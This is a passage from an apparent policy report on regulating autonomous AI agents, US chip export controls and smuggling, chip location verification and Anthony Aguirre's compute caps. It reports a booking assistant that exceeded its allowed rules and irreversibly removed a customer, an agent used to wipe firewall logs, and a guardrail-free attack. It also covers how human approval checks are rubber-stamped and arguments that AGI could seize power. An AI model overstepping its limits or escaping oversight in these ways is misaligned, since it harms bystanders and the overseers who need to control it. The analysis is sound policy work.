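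His claim about revenue is plausible for the whole package but wrong for the fourth property alone, because customers now pay for long unattended work. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that its coding agent would stop asking most users to approve individual steps. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Among business customers, developers who use this mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). One customer, Nuro, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning.

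Those figures come from a seller. The developers who adopted the mode may already have been busier, and more changes don't always make software better. Long runs were also rare until recently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between one stop and the next, lasted no more than about 45 seconds. But the longest turns were quickly getting longer. In October 2025, one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The models can handle longer tasks than that. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), leading models had nearly reached the top of its expanded set of long software tasks. A ban on long unsupervised runs would therefore cost the companies more each year.

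Taking hacking tools and unguarded models away from those runs would hardly affect a customer who wants faster software. It would hinder security work, where testers remove guardrails on purpose and defenders use hacking tools to find holes in their own systems. Newport's rule would need an exception for both, although the attack on Hugging Face began in a test with the guardrails removed.

### Restricting what an agent can reach

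A milder approach is to let organisations use agents but limit the damage each one can do. Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) set out this approach in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (1 May 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest first checking whether a simpler fix would work, such as dropping a repetitive process.

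Much of the advice concerns access rights. An agent should have the minimum access it needs for its task, get high-level credentials only when it needs them, and be unable to expand its own permissions. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying the evidence. If it could write only to the software it updates, it could not alter the logs, however the insider phrased the request.

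The agencies' other main safeguard is human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system, deleting important records or making outgoing network connections. The people who design or operate the agent, not the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also recommend limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and logs that agents cannot alter.

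These rules are easier to apply than a ban on full autonomy because nobody has to define full autonomy. An inspector can check whether an agent's list of permissions includes the firewall logs. But the document is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

Deciding in advance which tasks are low-risk is also hard. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that was asked in August to book gym classes. It altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not undo the removal. Few people would have considered booking a gym class risky. Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions would have prevented the removal if the assistant or its program had recognised it as irreversible. Tighter permissions on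 the gym's side would have prevented it even if neither had.

### An agent that works overnight

An engineer at a software company tells a coding agent to make a slow program run faster. The agent starts at seven in the evening, and everyone goes home. It can read the company's code, write and run new code, and connect to any site on the internet. The model has its normal guardrails, and the agent program blocks the usual list of dangerous commands. The engineer reads the result at nine the next morning. The proposals, if enacted as written, would apply different rules to this agent.

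| Proposal | Would it forbid the agent? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Yes on their scale, because the agent writes and runs code. On the longer definition, yes if that code can escape fixed limits. | Running the code in a sandbox that the agent cannot alter satisfies the longer definition. |
| Adewumi and colleagues | No, because the engineer set the goal. | Telling the agent to choose its own projects, with no responsible oversight, would make it unlawful. |
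| Newport | No, because it has only the fourth property. | Adding hacking tools and removing both the guardrails and the checks would make it unlawful. |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Yes, because nobody approves its outgoing connections. | A person could approve a short list of sites before leaving, and the agent would wait for permission to use any other. |

The open internet connection causes most of the difficulty. With a sandbox and a short list of approved sites, the company could run its agent under all of these rules except the literal wording of the four-star level. It would lose some work, because an agent that needed an unlisted site at 2 a.m. would be idle until 9 a.m.

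The list also has to be the right one. A coding agent usually needs somewhere to download software components, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal system for storing software. Without a list, even Newport's rule is hard to apply to this agent, because it could download hacking tools during the night. An inspector who found one of Newport's four properties at seven in the evening might find two by midnight.

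### Why a ban would be hard to enforce

Mitchell and colleagues sum up a fully autonomous agent in two instructions: create code from the user's request, then execute it. A real agent program is longer but still easy to write, so users could soon replace any specific product that officials banned.

A product's autonomy also depends on how people set it. Claude Code users can change it with a keyboard shortcut, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. People loosen the controls as they get used to the tool. According to Anthropic's usage study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. A ban on developing fully autonomous agents would leave unclear whether Anthropic or its customer had developed one.

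A law could make companies remove that setting from their own products, but it would not reach customers who write their own agent program and pay only for access to the model. Anthropic receives their requests one by one and has no reliable way to group them into sessions, so it cannot tell a twelve-hour run from a series of unrelated questions. It also can't see whether a person checks the results afterwards. The company could therefore only guess if a regulator asked it to list its customers' most autonomous agents.

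Requiring human approval has a different problem, which is that people stop reading the requests. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see. Most of those commands are probably safe, so to test whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one harmless prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company was promoting that check, but the gap is very large. A law that required human approval and ruled out the automated check could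 make agents less safe.

Approval still seems to work when the question is important and doesn't come up every minute. In the same data, when Claude Code presents a whole plan before starting, users reject it 39 percent of the time, so they evidently do read it. In its usage study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. The estimate relied on Claude's own reading of the records, and nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. Even so, a rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt people far less than one covering every action, and they would be more likely to think before answering.

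Anthropic opposes laws that would make people approve every step, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It wants regulators to ask whether someone can watch an agent and intervene. Its experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its evidence fits the Five Eyes advice, which also keeps approval for high-impact actions. An agent that runs overnight while everyone is asleep also fails Anthropic's test.

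These rules work best when a company controls the user's access to the model. In June the US government got Mythos 5 and Fable 5 switched off with one letter. A letter would not work for an open-weight model, because its developer has no control over the copies. Anyone with a copy can train the guardrails out of it, run it with any agent program, and keep no logs. Running an agent on an open-weight model takes little skill. On 14 November the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a single command that starts an agent for exploring a database. The agent uses a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, that runs on the user's own computer. Willison's agent is harmless, but the same model could just as easily run in a program with no checks.

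A government could still prosecute people for the damage their agents do. It could also forbid the publication of more powerful models, though defenders sometimes rely on open-weight models, as Hugging Face did in July. Hardware puts some limit on what the copies already in circulation can do. One computer can run a small model and a few agents, but running hundreds of agents at once, as in the July operation, takes many AI chips.

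## US chip export controls and the smuggling of Nvidia chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, on the reasoning that a country short of chips will struggle to train the most powerful models or run agents in large numbers. The controls have also tested whether a government can keep track of chips after they leave the factory, and smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of them into China.

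### What a Chinese company can buy

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. In October 2023 it extended them to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid them by taking delivery in another country, such as Singapore. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that this rule still applies, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

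Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse any licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. To qualify, a chip needs a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000, so the bureau still presumes that it will refuse licences for it.

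The seller must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that shipments of the product to China will total no more than half of those to users in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips go to the United States first. There, an independent laboratory tests samples and the government collects a 25 percent tariff.

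In November 2026 the bureau added licence requirements for five more countries and for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies.

| Sale | Treatment in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| B200 or similar to a buyer in China | Needs a licence, which the bureau presumes it will refuse |
| H200 or similar, from the United States to a buyer in China | Needs a licence, which the bureau considers case by case |
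| Advanced AI chip to a Chinese-headquartered company outside China and the United States | Needs a licence, which the bureau presumes it will refuse |
| Advanced AI chip to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Needs a licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States |
| Advanced AI chip to a data centre in any country that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Needs a licence |
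| AI chip to a Chinese company inside the United States | Needs no licence |

Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) identifies the loophole in the last row. McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so the administration could not relax them on its own.

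### Approvals and deliveries

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a set of them. They covered 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips for China, of which the bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

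Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By late August ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but has since stopped shipping them without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing was by then withholding approval for large imports, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland.

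Those last two figures are hard to reconcile. H100s in two of the known smuggling cases were worth about $25,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Earlier sales are unlikely to explain the difference if deliveries were still very small in July. The number of licensed chips that have already reached China, which includes Hong Kong under US rules, is therefore publicly uncertain by several hundred thousand.

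### Why deny chips, and why sell them

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, compares AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons. A terrorist group that wanted AI to help it design a virus would need computing power, so governments should know where advanced chips are and keep them away from such groups. Owners would have to tell the government when they resold or moved chips, and inspectors would compare the chips on site with the records. The chips could also have features that confirm their location or disable them in the wrong place. The strategy depends more on deterrence against rival states such as China, because each side could sabotage the other's attempt to build superintelligence.

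The comparison works better for training AI models than for running them. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but a group that downloaded an open-weight model, or stole a closed one, might need only a few to run it. A government would have to track almost every chip to stop such a group, but could lose track of a few thousand and still prevent secret frontier training.

Nvidia argues instead that selling American chips abroad helps keep the United States ahead. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". In Nvidia's view, developers who write software for its chips have a reason to keep buying them. If the United States refuses to sell, its rivals get the customers, and the revenue to improve their own chips. Huang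 agreed that Americans should get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

Events in 2026 only partly support this. Washington agreed to sell the H200, and Beijing then limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the approvals had come too late because domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market. Permission to buy Nvidia chips was therefore not enough to keep China on American technology. Nvidia, which makes money from the policy it recommends, could answer that three years of controls had taught Beijing not to rely on American technology.

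### The smuggling cases

Smugglers often hide the real buyer behind a front company in a country where the sale is legal. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which US authorities say three men invented buyers in Thailand. In October 2023, one of them allegedly placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. The order failed because of another company's compliance checks. In a Florida case, prosecutors say a fake property company in Tampa sent 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Police and customs officers stopped two further shipments.

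Of the larger cases, the one with the strongest evidence involves Hao Global, a Texas company that pleaded guilty. Its plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. The two largest cases are much less certain.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. One is a co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that the men sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that sent most of them on to China through brokers. The indictment specifically traces only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

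The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. It imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia counted the chips at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may be in China, in a warehouse or with another customer, and investigators have not publicly established which. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has taken over the investigation from the Commerce Department.

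Some warning signs were visible early. McGuire writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore company took it over and three weeks after Commerce blocked chip sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world. Megaspeed had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then promised to rent chips from Megaspeed, which raised billions of dollars to buy them. Sellers needed no licence because the company was Singaporean on paper.

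Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. One possible source is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Aivres can buy AI chips without a licence because it is in the United States.

Trade records also provide evidence of smuggling. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to identify routes by which restricted chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though honest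 errors can also make such records disagree, and not every server contains AI chips.

### From "no evidence" to the Senate

In 2025, while Nvidia was seeking licences to sell chips to China, Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that after the Super Micro charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether such remarks had misled the officials who granted Nvidia's licences.

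Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Nvidia's board had reinstated him shortly before, after he resigned over personal misconduct, including an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. But he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He told Warren that his earlier statements were not lies, because he had believed Megaspeed was not sending chips to China.

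The distinction matters legally because many export rules depend on what a seller knew, and Commerce's guidance treats ignoring unexplained warning signs as a form of knowledge. Asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, Huang said that inspections had left Nvidia thinking that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Yet in November 2025 he was still denying that chips were being diverted, according to a letter from Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. A customer's reluctance to open boxes does not prove smuggling, but it is arguably evidence of it.

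Senators also asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire called Huang's answers "evasive and noncommittal" and thinks investigators will have to use records from Nvidia and its customers to work out how many chips went to each data centre.

### How many chips got through

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had taken computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The paper gives a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's.

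Epoch AI reached it from two directions. One starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain:

smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces that figure to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. The last step has the largest effect. If 200,000 of the chips in known cases reached China, the total is 250,000 if investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling and 2 million if they detect 10 percent. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000.

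The other direction starts with the black market in China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of the trade that goes through sellers

Journalists have found dozens of sellers of smuggled chips, some offering a few dozen a month and others thousands at a time. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and gets a median estimate of 700,000 smuggled chips. It combines this estimate with one based on known smuggling cases, giving more weight to the latter.

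Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's black-market method also borrows from CNAS, so the overlap is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Epoch AI's other method depends heavily on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in its table of known cases. The estimate would fall if the missing Megaspeed chips were found in a Malaysian warehouse.

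Even so, the low end of Epoch AI's range is large. If all 879,000 chips that Commerce approved in 2026 were H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, the licences would cover more computing power than Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered by the end of 2025. So licensing policy may affect China's total computing power as much as enforcement does.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification, a technical check on which country or site a chip is in, could reveal some smuggling without sending an inspector. The usual design measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

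1. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key in each chip and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but cannot produce it.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and records how long the round trip took.
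5. The server converts that time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it, and compares the result with the chip's registered location.

The number has to be random so that nobody can record an old answer and replay it from somewhere else. The distance follows from the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within

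200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

of the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend, equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. All of these make the chip look farther away than it is. A smuggler can add delay too, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

Whether locating a chip to within 1,000 km is enough to rule out China depends on where the server is. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is not in China. The same reply to a server in Bangkok would not rule out China, because the nearest part of China is only about 830 km away. The Bangkok server would have to receive a reply within about 8 milliseconds, or a second server elsewhere could narrow the area. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast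 as light through fibre, so a careful verifier would allow for a larger radius.

The check fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key, because another device near the server could then respond in its place. It also depends on the server being trustworthy and in the right place. A slow connection may make a chip look suspicious even when it is where it should be, and a chip that its owner has disconnected won't respond. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether a failure to respond leads to an inspection, a fine or nothing.

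### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own checks

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have location verification before they are exported. Companies would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The bill was still before Congress in May 2026, when Gerut listed it among proposals to tighten export controls.

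The chip industry says the requirement may be infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who has designed chips, says the technology is readily available and that Nvidia has already built much of it into its products. Foster and the industry may have different standards in mind. A timing check that roughly locates an honest customer's chip needs little new hardware. It is much harder to build a check that still works when the owner is trying to extract the chip's key in a laboratory, and manufacturers may not be able to add one to chips they have already sold.

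Nvidia has since shown that the easier version is feasible. Huang told the Senate that the company had developed and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and Mollman reports that the software helps identify where chips are. When Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. A smuggler would not install it, so an optional check mostly confirms the location of chips that nobody is hiding. If the check were legally required, a chip's failure to respond would be suspicious.

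Nvidia announced tighter export safeguards on 30 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026). It has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls. It also says it provides no service or support for diverted systems. But the company has a commercial interest in not looking too closely at a customer that spends billions, and Huang told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

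The government also has limited resources to enforce the controls. Gerut reports that the administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions at the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls. Cases can take years to reach court, and by then the chips may be too outdated to be worth recovering.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can rent time over the internet on chips in Malaysia, without owning them or bringing them into China. Until recently this was generally legal. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS smuggling estimate, calculates that smuggled chips and rented foreign chips together probably make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China. Location verification would not detect the rentals, because the chips are where their owners say they are.

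The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, either at one data centre or across several that work together.

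At about 16,000 per chip, that is roughly 750 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, they would need about ten months to reach the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than 40 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The licensing threshold is low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model at any one unlicensed site. It is less effective against agents, which can run in small groups at unconnected sites. A company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers and run thousands of agents without any provider exceeding the threshold.

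The rule covers chips already in use as well as new sales. Data centres that were providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because buyers there might pass chips on. A company like Megaspeed would now have to apply for a licence before importing even one H100. But officials would still have to find out who really owned the company, and who the real customers were when an intermediary rented the computing power.

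### Chips made in China

American controls have much less influence over chips that Chinese companies make. Huawei and others already sell AI chips in China, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports give Chinese customers another reason to buy them. Output is still limited because Chinese factories have no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. The memory shortage probably limits production more than a shortage of processors does, but it may ease within a few years as Chinese memory makers try to catch up.

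The US tries to slow this by restricting chipmaking tools as well as chips. The MATCH Act, which McGuire also expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which are one step less advanced than its extreme-ultraviolet machines. Tools also reach China illegally. In February 2026 the bureau fined the American company Applied Materials $252 million for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary.

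Chinese designers have also tried to use shell companies to have chips made abroad. The November rule makes it harder for factories such as TSMC's to accept orders for advanced chips from designers that the US government has not approved. These measures do not help with chips that Chinese companies design, make and sell inside China, because the United States has no sales records for them and no right to inspect them.

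### Accounting for every chip

Several wider proposals need much better records than the United States has now. A worldwide chip register would have to include chips that have already been smuggled, and a system that requires chips to have a licence to run would have to deal with the millions of older chips that run without one. The export ban in Sanders's data centre bill would give smugglers more borders to exploit and more customers willing to pay.

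The share of chips that officials can find is a poor measure of a chip register's success, because even a small missing share can provide a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips smuggled to China made up 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. If those chips were gathered in one place and ran at half speed, they could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 18 days. In practice they are far less useful, because they are spread among many buyers, and some lots are small. A register could therefore tolerate some missing chips if inspectors could find any large site where someone had gathered them, for example by looking for its power supply.

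The Megaspeed case also shows that counting chips can reveal when some are missing. Nvidia had a record of the company's imports, and when it visited the company's data centres, it found far fewer chips. The failure came afterwards, when chips continued to arrive through other sellers and nobody publicly explained where the missing ones had gone. A government register that tracked each serial number through every resale would have exposed the shortfall sooner, if inspectors had the right to open the boxes.

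An agreement in which China promised to register every chip would have a large advantage over export controls, because it would give Chinese police a reason to pursue people who sell smuggled Nvidia chips. Selling them is not illegal inside China today, so traders there can advertise openly and buyers risk little. The register would also cover Huawei's chips. Without China, it would miss both the smuggled chips and the growing number that are made in China and stay there.

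## Anthony Aguirre's proposal to cap computing power

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes worldwide caps on the computing power used to train and run a model, backed by new liability and safety laws. Unlike export controls, which try to keep advanced chips away from particular countries, the caps would limit what anyone may do with the chips, in the United States as much as in China. He is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, but he wrote the essay in his own name.

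### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI (artificial general intelligence) as standing for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks with real-world effects and little human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. He defines "full" AGI as able to do roughly all the mental work that top experts can, and superintelligence as going far beyond that.

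Many useful systems have only one or two of the three properties. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, is expert only at predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-4 could write about almost anything, but it was below expert level and needed a person to direct it. Aguirre would keep systems like these because people can still manage them. He thinks humans are so effective because they combine all three properties, so a system that also combined them could replace people outright.

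It could also escape their control. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that a capable agent may take power because power helps with almost any goal, but that people may also hand power to it. He imagines a chief executive whose competitors all use AI advisers. The advice is consistently good, the executive no longer understands how the system produces its results, and eventually the executive just clicks "yes, go ahead". Claude Code's users are already close to this in programming, where they approve 97 percent of its permission prompts.

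Aguirre would worry about AGI even if it were perfectly obedient. Employers could use it to replace their workers, and no safety filter would stop them because this use is permitted. A government that saw a rival about to obtain it would also have a reason to sabotage the project or go to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter countries from racing to superintelligence, whereas Aguirre expects sabotage to escalate.

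### Four measures

Aguirre would have governments forbid superintelligence and manage the general-purpose systems that fall short of it. A ban needs a line that officials can measure, so he draws it in compute. But in *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of the essay, he concedes that compute is a blunt tool. Unless the cap were quite low, it probably would not prevent an AGI powerful enough to do serious damage. He therefore proposes four measures:

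- Accounting. Developers would report the compute used for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation.
- Caps. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both figures later.
- Liability. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems did.
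- Regulation. A new agency would probably license systems, with stricter conditions for the more dangerous ones.

Aguirre's accounting rules would prevent a developer from training a large model, using its answers to train a small one (a technique known as distillation), and reporting only the small one's compute. The developer would also have to count the large model's training and the compute that went into preparing data and fine-tuning. Aguirre would not count trial models that people had looked at and discarded, so a company could still run hundreds of experiments under the cap and learn from all of them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would restrict those experiments by limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, the share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent.

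Aguirre proposes a cap on running speed because training is only one way to make AI more powerful. A trained model often does better on hard problems when it can use more compute. Its owner can also run it faster than people can follow, or run many copies at once.

American law normally requires an injured party to show that someone was at fault. Aguirre would apply strict liability, which already covers the transport of explosives, so a developer would owe damages even if it had been careful. Each company responsible for an AI system could be liable for the harm it caused, and the companies would have to divide the damages among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, reliably controllable, or trained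 and run with little compute.

Legislators could enact this liability rule quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. If the rule had been in force in July and OpenAI's model had qualified, Hugging Face could have claimed damages without proving that OpenAI was careless. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks and wants regulation to take over. His tiers use "safety cases", in which a developer presents evidence that the risk of major harm is acceptably low.

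| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold or GPT-4 | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
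| 4 | Above either compute cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### A closure led by the United States

Aguirre calls the ban "closing the gates" and gives an example of how the United States could begin it alone:

1. The president's administration, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. American diplomats urge other countries to do the same, and warn that the pause may end if they refuse.
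2. Within about a year, the government requires companies to register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers must add controls to their products. A group of connected chips capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second needs regular permission from a remote "governor", which receives data on how much computing the chips have done. By default, the governor is the company that sold them.
3. The United States, China and the other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Members impose rules at least as strict as the American ones, and use export controls to keep advanced chips from countries that stay out.
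4. The chips begin reporting directly to the agency. It agrees limits with the members, which make them law. The agency can lower the limits if better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous, or raise them if developers can prove that larger ones are safe.

As worded, the first step does not cover most AI chips, because Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. Aguirre presumably means chips designed in the United States. A bigger problem is the warning that the pause may end, which protects the United States from being the only country to stop but also lets any capable country end the pause by refusing to join. Aguirre accepts that at least the United States and China must each decide for themselves not to build superintelligence.

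### What the limits mean in chips

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, so the cap on running a model corresponds to

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

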